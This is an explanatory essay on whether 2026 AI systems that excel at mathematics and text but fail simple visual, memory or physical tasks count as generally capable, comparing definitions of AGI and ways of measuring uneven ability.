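# Whether AI systems strong at language but weak at simple grounded tasks count as generally capable

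## The question and the background it needs

The AI systems of 2026 do some things better than almost any person and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether such uneven systems should count as generally capable. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The best proven figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. These claims about Astra are OpenAI's own, though it has published the proof.

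A month later, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reported how the same model did on 522 questions about photographs and video clips that people answer at a glance. Astra got 53.6% right at its highest setting, while twenty human annotators got 93.1%. One question was how many white-haired people in a picture could touch the light pole without moving. Astra answered one, but the right answer is none, since they all stand too far away. Another was whether the letter "T" in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Astra answered that it would, because the two were "vertically aligned", but it would miss. No other company's model does clearly better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test on 22 October with 55.4%, and the margin of error is about four points either way.

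Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to calling Astra generally capable. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him at the launch as guessing that people will one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. AGI is roughly an AI system with broad abilities at about human level, though the exact definition is part of the dispute. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of general ability, had taken the other side in April, before Astra existed. "AI does not have general intelligence," he says in Metz (2026), *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*; in his view it has a lot of different skills. Better measurement alone won't settle this, because someone who accepts every number above still has to decide whether "general" refers to how much a system can do or how few gaps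 its abilities have.

The word "jagged" in Metz's title comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who wrote in 2024 of "jagged intelligence". People's abilities are uneven too, so jaggedness means unevenness compared with the typical human pattern. Karpathy's point was that many human abilities improve together from birth to adulthood, so one skill is a fair guide to another, but this is not true of AI systems. Metz gives an example that involves no pictures. AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, and they advised him to walk.

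### Models, benchmarks, harnesses and tools

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Developers train it mainly to predict text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over an enormous amount of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

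After training a model to predict text, developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts, say, thousands of mathematics problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Metz explains that this works where each attempt can be clearly judged, as with a sum or a program that can be tested. Creative writing and philosophy lack such clear tests. The text that models first learn from is also uneven, since the internet records a great deal about what people do on computers and comparatively little about what happens in a kitchen or a street.

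To let a language model process images, another network usually cuts each picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers of the same form as those that represent text tokens. Video is harder to fit in. Guo and colleagues sent whole video files to the models that accept them, but gave Astra and most others time-stamped still frames, shrunk to 768 pixels on the longer side. These models got two frames per second, up to a limit of 500 frames, so longer clips were sampled less often. The longest clip runs for 28 minutes, which means one frame every 3.4 seconds, and anything quicker than that can fall between two frames. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 10 frames to 500, Astra's score on the video questions rose by 17.9 points.

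The model outputs only tokens, so for it to act, a program has to read those tokens as commands. In a test of computer use, for instance, the model receives a picture of the screen and outputs a click at some position or a few keystrokes. The program carries these out and sends back a new picture. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has used the same approach to put language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Tasks like these are grounded, meaning that text alone is not enough and success depends on perceiving, tracking or acting on things in a physical or simulated setting.

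A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares it to a student exam. The scoring can be quite strict. In the test by Guo and colleagues, each question comes with a human-written answer and a list of facts that a correct reply must contain, and a reply with only two of three required facts scores zero. The grader is itself a language model, which is given the list and the human answer but not the picture. Exams of this kind have known answers, but a recent benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI goes further. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a set of tasks drawn from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 out of a catalogued 1,217 are still unsolved.

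A benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness, which is the software that passes the task to the model, controls what the model remembers between steps and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can change the score enormously. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like worlds that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, on a lower reasoning setting, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning state from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says that nothing about the model changed between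 the two runs. It also describes the Standard harness as stripping out memory after every move, which is a bit too strong, since the model can keep notes.

A tool is a separate program that the model can call on, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a program that crops and enlarges part of an image. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, and the harness runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. A bare model has no outside tools and only a minimal interface to the task, while a tool-augmented system is a model together with such aids. The border between them is not always sharp, because a harness that stores notes for later use already serves as an external memory.

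### Moravec's observation

The contrast between hard mathematics and easy light poles has a long history. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He was writing from experience with machines that struggled to cross a room. People now call this Moravec's paradox. On this account, reasoning needs very little computation, while seeing and moving need a huge amount.

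His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, grasp and find their way for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is recent, so humans do it slowly and rather badly, and they assume the task itself is difficult because they find it hard. On this account, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much work it takes, and engineers should expect the most recently evolved human skills to be the easiest to copy.

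The claim that reasoning takes little computation was right about checkers but wrong as a general rule. Chollet's first ARC-AGI benchmark is a fair test of it, since its coloured-grid puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, and Moravec himself listed intelligence tests among the easy tasks. Science News, citing Chollet, reports that when OpenAI's o3 made its breakthrough on these puzzles, it cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The price has since fallen to $0.17 per puzzle for the successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi relayed in late November 2026 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That figure leaves out the cost of training, and price is only a rough measure of computation.

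Moravec's claim about perception now holds for some visual tasks but not others. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested Astra and five other systems on 34 visual capabilities. Astra read text in images as well as people do and beat a dedicated model at finding objects in pictures. It did much worse on tasks that require exact measurements. When it rebuilt a scene in three dimensions from several views, its error was about 2.3 times that of the specialist model, though few people could produce an accurate depth map either. In some cases Moravec's order is reversed. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) gave models box-pushing puzzles, once as an image and once as text, and the switch changed the success rates of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than five points. Both models read the board well enough, although a puzzle board is much tidier visually than a street.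 Their failures came from planning, and became more frequent as the plans got longer.

Moravec still looks closest to right about movement, although the gap is narrowing there too. On the robotics benchmark Ember-0, thezvi reports a score of 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from a previous best of 20%.

Moravec's observation has held up better than his evolutionary explanation for it. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) cites an example from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, in which a leading model that can solve graduate physics problems reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Clock reading is only a few centuries old and children have to learn it at school, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be easy for machines. Exame's partial explanation is that photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show the same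 few times, such as ten past ten, and a model can memorise those without learning the rule. Together with Metz's account of training, this suggests a different pattern, in which machines do well where examples are plentiful and varied or where a program can check the answer. Old bodily skills mostly meet neither condition, which would explain why Moravec's prediction came out right so often. Any such pattern calls for caution, because the anecdotes leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both.

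### Where the term AGI comes from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. The phrase caught on only after it was coined a second time. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2007. IBM credits Goertzel with popularizing the term, which he contrasted with "narrow AI", meaning systems that work only within one domain.

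The standard example of a narrow system was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of people with more limited aims, some of whose work later advanced machine intelligence. Mitchell adds that the common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. The goal then largely left out what Moravec had found hard for machines, which bears directly on the example of Astra and the light pole.

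### Capability, understanding and effects

Arguments about AGI often conflate what a system can do, whether it understands anything or is conscious, and how it will affect the world. Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as generally capable is a question about what it can do.

A system's effects may be larger or smaller than its capability suggests. Pocket calculators have been better at addition than any accountant since the 1960s, as Metz points out, but they haven't replaced accountants. A very capable system may be too expensive to use much, while a limited one can disrupt classrooms across a country. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells Science News that he doesn't think it matters whether current systems are generally intelligent. That is a reasonable view about what to use them for, but the question still matters because the label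 can affect policy. Scientific American mentions that some governments' strategies and policies refer to AGI, so what they cover depends on what the word means.

Understanding is harder to separate from capability. An older term, "strong AI", goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who asked whether a computer running the right program would thereby have a mind. Two systems could pass exactly the same tests and still differ on that, so a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris graded systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. Mitchell worries that a good mark on a bar exam does not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can adapt. This is also a worry about capability, because the two will behave differently on a case that neither has seen before. Testers can check for that difference with new cases, without a theory of consciousness.

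## What "general" means in the competing definitions

Suppose an AI system writes as well as a professional author and does mathematics at research level, but can't reliably read an analogue clock. It remembers what people tell it during the day, but every morning it starts again as it was when its training ended. It matches a well-educated adult at everything else a person can do at a computer, and it has no body.

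The system is imaginary, but real models have had both gaps. In the AI Index's example, a leading model read clocks correctly only about half the time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 no points for storing new memories. The memory gap matters much more in practice. Few people would turn down an assistant for being unable to read a clock, since every phone shows the time in digits, but an assistant who had to relearn the job every morning would be very hard to employ. Definitions of AGI differ on whether the imaginary system is general and on how much each gap counts.

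### Work, coffee and profit

Early standards for general intelligence assumed physical skill. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The imaginary system fails this test because it has no body, and its skill at mathematics doesn't help.

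OpenAI's charter, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so physical tasks count. But the definition only requires "most" such work, so a system without a body could qualify if desk work makes up more than half of the total. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure that share by wages, hours or occupations. It also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, and outperforming the average adult at tax law is much easier than outperforming tax lawyers.

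Under this definition, a system's inability to read a clock hardly matters, because very little paid work depends on it. The memory gap probably does disqualify the system, because professional work often runs for weeks and depends on what someone learned about a client days earlier. A system that needs a new briefing every morning isn't highly autonomous. Software that saved notes overnight might close part of the gap, though people dispute whether such help counts as the system's own ability.

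Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* applies a stricter definition to the models of 2026, under which an AI counts as AGI if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. He finds that the models clearly don't meet this definition yet. Some people reply that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd thinks that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, AGI doesn't exist yet either.

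Any definition of "general" based on work sets a standard that changes over time. When machines do a task cheaply, its price falls, and so does its share of economically valuable work. Hardly anyone now earns a living by adding up columns of figures. A system could take over one occupation after another while the economy shifted towards work it still couldn't do.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered a cruder, purely financial definition of AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under this definition, neither gap matters unless it drives customers away. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and this objection is hard to answer.

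### Performance and breadth

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and breadth. Performance runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". An emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The next three levels correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. A general system has to perform at its level on a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. Physical ability would make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require it.

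A system can hold a level while doing worse on a few tasks, because the rating depends on most of them, so the clock doesn't change the imaginary system's rating. The system is at least an emerging AGI, and its skill with text might make it a competent one. Its memory is harder to judge. The framework requires a system to learn new skills, and this one does, but it loses them overnight, and the framework has no rule about how long a skill must last.

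Scientific American points out a larger omission: Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general or how to establish the human baseline. Morris calls the choice of tasks an active area of research. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) begins to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The lack of a fixed test may also have led to misunderstandings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level, but Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI.

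### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Without the weights he attaches to different tasks and skill levels, his formula is roughly:

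intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is the information it gets while practising. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs a lot from the practice. If two people reach the same level at a new card game, one after three hands and the other after three hundred, the first has shown more intelligence, unless she already knew a very similar game.

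This makes the imaginary system's mathematics weak evidence that it is general, since it may have trained on millions of problems. Its failure to read a clock is also weak evidence against it. A tester would have to explain how the hands work and give the system a few practice clocks. If it then read new clocks correctly, the gap was only in its training, but if it still failed after a thousand examples, that would count heavily against it. The definition doesn't handle the memory gap well, because the system may learn a skill efficiently in an hour but need another hour to relearn it every day. Whether bodily tasks count depends on the range of tasks the tester chooses.

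So Chollet's formula can't be used to judge the imaginary system until someone measures how it learns, and even then the formula gives an amount of intelligence, with no threshold for AGI. Prior knowledge is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody knows exactly what a model has learned from a large part of the internet. Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid this problem by requiring only basic concepts that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

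After OpenAI's o3 did well on those puzzles in December 2024, he also gave a more practical criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, failing the clock task alone disqualifies the imaginary system.

### A weighted sum over every environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and later helped write Levels of AGI, had worked on a much more abstract definition with Marcus Hutter. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, relate that the two condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula:

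Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ takes each action and returns an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence score.

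Under this definition, no weakness can disqualify an agent, because strength in other environments can always make up for it. The imaginary system's failure with clocks barely lowers its score, because a world that contains photographs of clocks takes a very long program to describe and so gets a tiny weight. Worlds in which people write novels or make coffee also get tiny weights, so bodily tasks count in principle but hardly affect the total. Forgetting lowers the score more, since it reduces the reward in any environment, simple or complex, where the agent needs something it learned more than a day ago.

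The formula makes "a wide range" precise, but nobody can use it to grade a real system. No program can calculate K for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Like Chollet's, the definition sets no threshold for AGI.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They base their measurement on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many kinds of test and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom. Hendrycks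 and colleagues score ten broad domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. They published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The last column gives the highest score the imaginary system could get under their rules.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 | 10 |
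| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 | 8 |
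| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** | **88%** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the two real models come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 come from mathematics and reasoning, and none come from long-term storage.

Each domain has smaller parts with their own tests. A system gets both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and hasn't memorised them. In science, top marks in any two of the American AP exams in physics, chemistry and biology earn the full two points. For induction, a system takes Raven's matrices once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns no points below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th. In the speed tests, any time a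 model spends "thinking" counts against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. This makes their definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, since a company can't train on questions that a tester has yet to write. But testers have to do much of the grading by hand, and different graders can arrive at different totals, so small differences between scores are hard to interpret.

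The imaginary system loses two points for failing the clock test, because it must score above 80% on each of five visual reasoning tests, including charts, mental rotation and clock reading, to earn any points for visual reasoning. It loses all ten points for long-term storage because it forgets. To test storage, testers must ask about the information in a new session, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, with external tools off. The system's total is therefore 88%, and since only 100% counts as AGI, either gap alone would disqualify it. Motor skills and touch aren't scored. The closest thing to a bodily task is moving a mouse pointer, which is worth one point and can be done with a virtual mouse.

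The standard is considerably stricter than its name suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra, some multivariate calculus and a score in the top tenth of people on Raven's matrices. Many well-educated adults would fall short of that, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas. A system also earns points for generating short videos, which no person can do unaided, because they treat this as a stand-in for imagination.

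Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, but it would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and objects to averaging the scores at all, because strong domains can hide weak ones. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is for a model that was by then a year old and provides little evidence about Astra.

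### Human test theory and machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how test scores vary between people. A person who is good at one kind of visual puzzle is usually good at others, so a psychologist can test a few and infer the rest. Language models learn in a different way from different material, so the same inference may fail for them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They note that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other tests, but not necessarily how AI systems do, and they give this uncertainty as their reason for weighting all ten domains equally.

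That is a fair response, but it weakens the case for the ten domains. If the human correlations don't hold for machines, the theory no longer explains why speed should count as much as mathematics, or why clock tasks belong with mental rotation. The domains are then only a well-organised list of things people can do. The list is still useful, especially since Hendrycks and colleagues test the narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another, but it doesn't reveal the natural parts of a machine's intelligence, if there are any.

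A different objection is that human tests depend on culture. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells Scientific American that IQ tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that almost no one could have passed a few hundred years ago, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. Clock reading fits his argument. It was a basic skill for children in the twentieth century and may be a curiosity by the twenty-second, but it would be strange if a system became more general because people stopped making clocks with hands. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their examples depend on English and aren't culturally neutral.

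### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would drop intelligence from the evaluation of AI. They think testers often make two unnecessary assumptions, that intelligence is a real inner property that explains success and that some fixed set of tasks reveals it. Their analogy is an engineer who tunes a sports robot only for handball and badminton, because those are the sports on the test, and then finds that it can't play polo. They would prefer to measure how well a system does across the whole range of tasks that matter.

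Models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This is fairly weak evidence, since people may vote for a pleasant style, and the mismatch could count against LMArena just as well.

Their basic definition of a model's generality is its average score f(t), between 0 and 1, over tasks t drawn from Q, the distribution that sets how likely each task is to come up. Physical tasks count if Q includes them. The imaginary system loses a little for clocks and more for forgetting, by amounts that depend entirely on Q.

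Dhar and colleagues point out that average success isn't enough to measure generality, because one system may fail only trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only the hardest. They therefore plot ψ(h), the average success on tasks of difficulty h, against h. They measure the spread of the successes by S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, and take 1/S as a direct measure of generality. A small spread is supposed to mean that the system does well on easy tasks and then declines cleanly as tasks get harder.

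The curve ψ separates the two systems, but the spread doesn't. If difficulty runs from 0 to 20, a system that solves only the tasks up to 10 has S² = 10³/12, or about 83. A system that solves only the tasks above 10 has the same S², because the formula measures how scattered the successes are, not where they lie. A system that solves every task from 0 to 20 has S² of about 667, so by this measure the best of the three is the least general. Looking at the whole curve avoids this problem, but 1/S on its own is a poor measure of generality.

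A task's difficulty also depends on who is doing it. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task. Reading a clock takes people little effort, so the imaginary system's failure to do it seems bizarre. But if machines need more computation to see than to reason, as Moravec believed, clock reading is a harder task for them and the failure seems quite ordinary.

### Doubts about the concept

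Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that even human intelligence is not general. One of his examples is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If a device shuffled those fibres in a fixed random order, all the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun thinks a person could never learn to see well through it, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. He believes people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

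Hassabis has a point, because nobody who calls people generally intelligent means that they can solve every possible problem. But LeCun is right that "general" has to refer to some range of tasks. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer can simulate, so human concerns have little weight in their measure. The other definitions limit the range to what people do, and then have to specify which people and which activities.

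Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the idea of general intelligence for a different reason. She tells Scientific American that abilities can work against each other. Young children's minds change easily, which makes them quick learners but poor long-term planners. If she is right, some unevenness is unavoidable, and a definition that allows no gaps may describe something that can't exist. Her argument applies less well to the imaginary system, since nobody has shown that being able to read clocks makes a system worse at mathematics.

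Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term "AGI" was once useful but has become almost useless. In a 2026 post she compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but is spread over a large area when you are inside it. When all AI was narrow, the term gave a clear direction. If AI had then improved evenly, from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, it has met some definitions while remaining far from others. Toner wants people to name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research, AI that adapts as well as humans do, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

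The reaction to Astra supports her. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. The consultancy Forrester then agreed with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, using its own definition, which requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester says Astra only just meets the threshold for learning, even though what it learns "dies with the run". The imaginary system could qualify on the same terms, and its greatest weakness would hardly count against it.

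In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical implications under any definition, because reaching AGI wouldn't suddenly change AI systems or their effects. The definitions are still useful, though, because someone who plans to leave the imaginary system in charge of a project for a month needs to know about its memory, whatever it's called.

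### Why the verdicts differ

People disagree about what "general" means partly because they use the word for different purposes. An economist wants to predict what will happen to jobs, so a failure matters in proportion to the work it prevents a system from doing. A psychologist comparing a system with a person wants a complete list of skills, including those with no practical use. Chollet wants to know how a system will cope with something new, which is hard to predict from its present skills.

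The definitions also differ in how they treat a gap. If a definition requires every ability, as the 100% threshold of Hendrycks and colleagues does, one small failure disqualifies a system. If it requires only most abilities, the same failure is irrelevant, and if it adds up scores, the failure lowers the total slightly. The clock example shows this difference most clearly because the failure is too minor to matter in any other way.

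| Definition | Is the imaginary system general? | Can't read clocks | Forgets overnight | Bodily tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | No | No effect | No effect | Required |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | Almost no effect | Probably disqualifies | Count as work |
| $100 billion in profit | Depends on sales | No direct effect | No direct effect | Count only if they earn money |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, at least "emerging" | No effect | Unclear | Not required |
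| Chollet's learning efficiency | No verdict without a test of learning | Counts if practice doesn't help | Unclear | Depend on the tasks chosen |
| Chollet's practical criterion | No | Disqualifies | Disqualifies | Depend on the tasks chosen |
| Legg and Hutter's sum | Gives a score, no verdict | Lowers it imperceptibly | Lowers it | Count, with tiny weight |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, at most 88% | Costs 2 points and disqualifies | Costs 10 points and disqualifies | Excluded |
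| Dhar and colleagues | Gives a score, no verdict | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it | Depend on the tasks chosen |
| Forrester | Yes, barely | No effect | Doesn't disqualify | Not required |

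## How unevenness is measured and added up

Applying a definition of AGI to a real system requires measuring how uneven the system's abilities are, then combining the measurements into a verdict. Choices at either step can change the verdict.

### The jagged frontier

The usual image for uneven AI, a jagged frontier, comes from a study of management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do. It calls the boundary jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. It used GPT-4, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

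*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), published by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, where some of the researchers work, summarises the experiment. The researchers tested the skill of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), then randomly gave each of them no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. In one kind of assignment, developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The less skilled half improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the rest.

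The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Of those working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis.

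This is good evidence that a hidden gap can mislead experienced people, but not that such gaps were common. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (One Useful Thing) that BCG chose the strategy case so that the AI would get it wrong, and that such a task was hard to find. The experiment also measured how consultants performed with AI, not what GPT-4 could do alone.

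### From a profile to an index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical measure of jaggedness. Morris also led the Google DeepMind group that produced Levels of AGI.

The tester first chooses what to compare. Theories of human cognition offer ten to twenty broad abilities, few enough to show on a chart, but researchers still have to check whether an AI that scores high on them does well at practical work. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but can be very long. One European list has about 14,000 entries. The tester could also use the tasks people actually give to AI, though these change as the economy does.

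The next step is to find out how people do on each task without tools. The tester needs their average score μ and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely their scores spread. The people can be a sample of all adults or a sample of experts. A model's score x then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Morris and colleagues clip each z-score at a limit such as 3, so anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. This keeps a single vastly superhuman skill, such as multiplying long numbers, from outweighing everything else. The clipped z-scores form the model's jaggedness profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends a profile, covering ten cognitive faculties and using tasks withheld from developers.

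The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores in the profile:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. J is 0 if the model's lead or deficit relative to people is the same on every task. If scores are clipped at −3 and 3, the maximum J is 3, which occurs when half the scores are 3 and half are −3.

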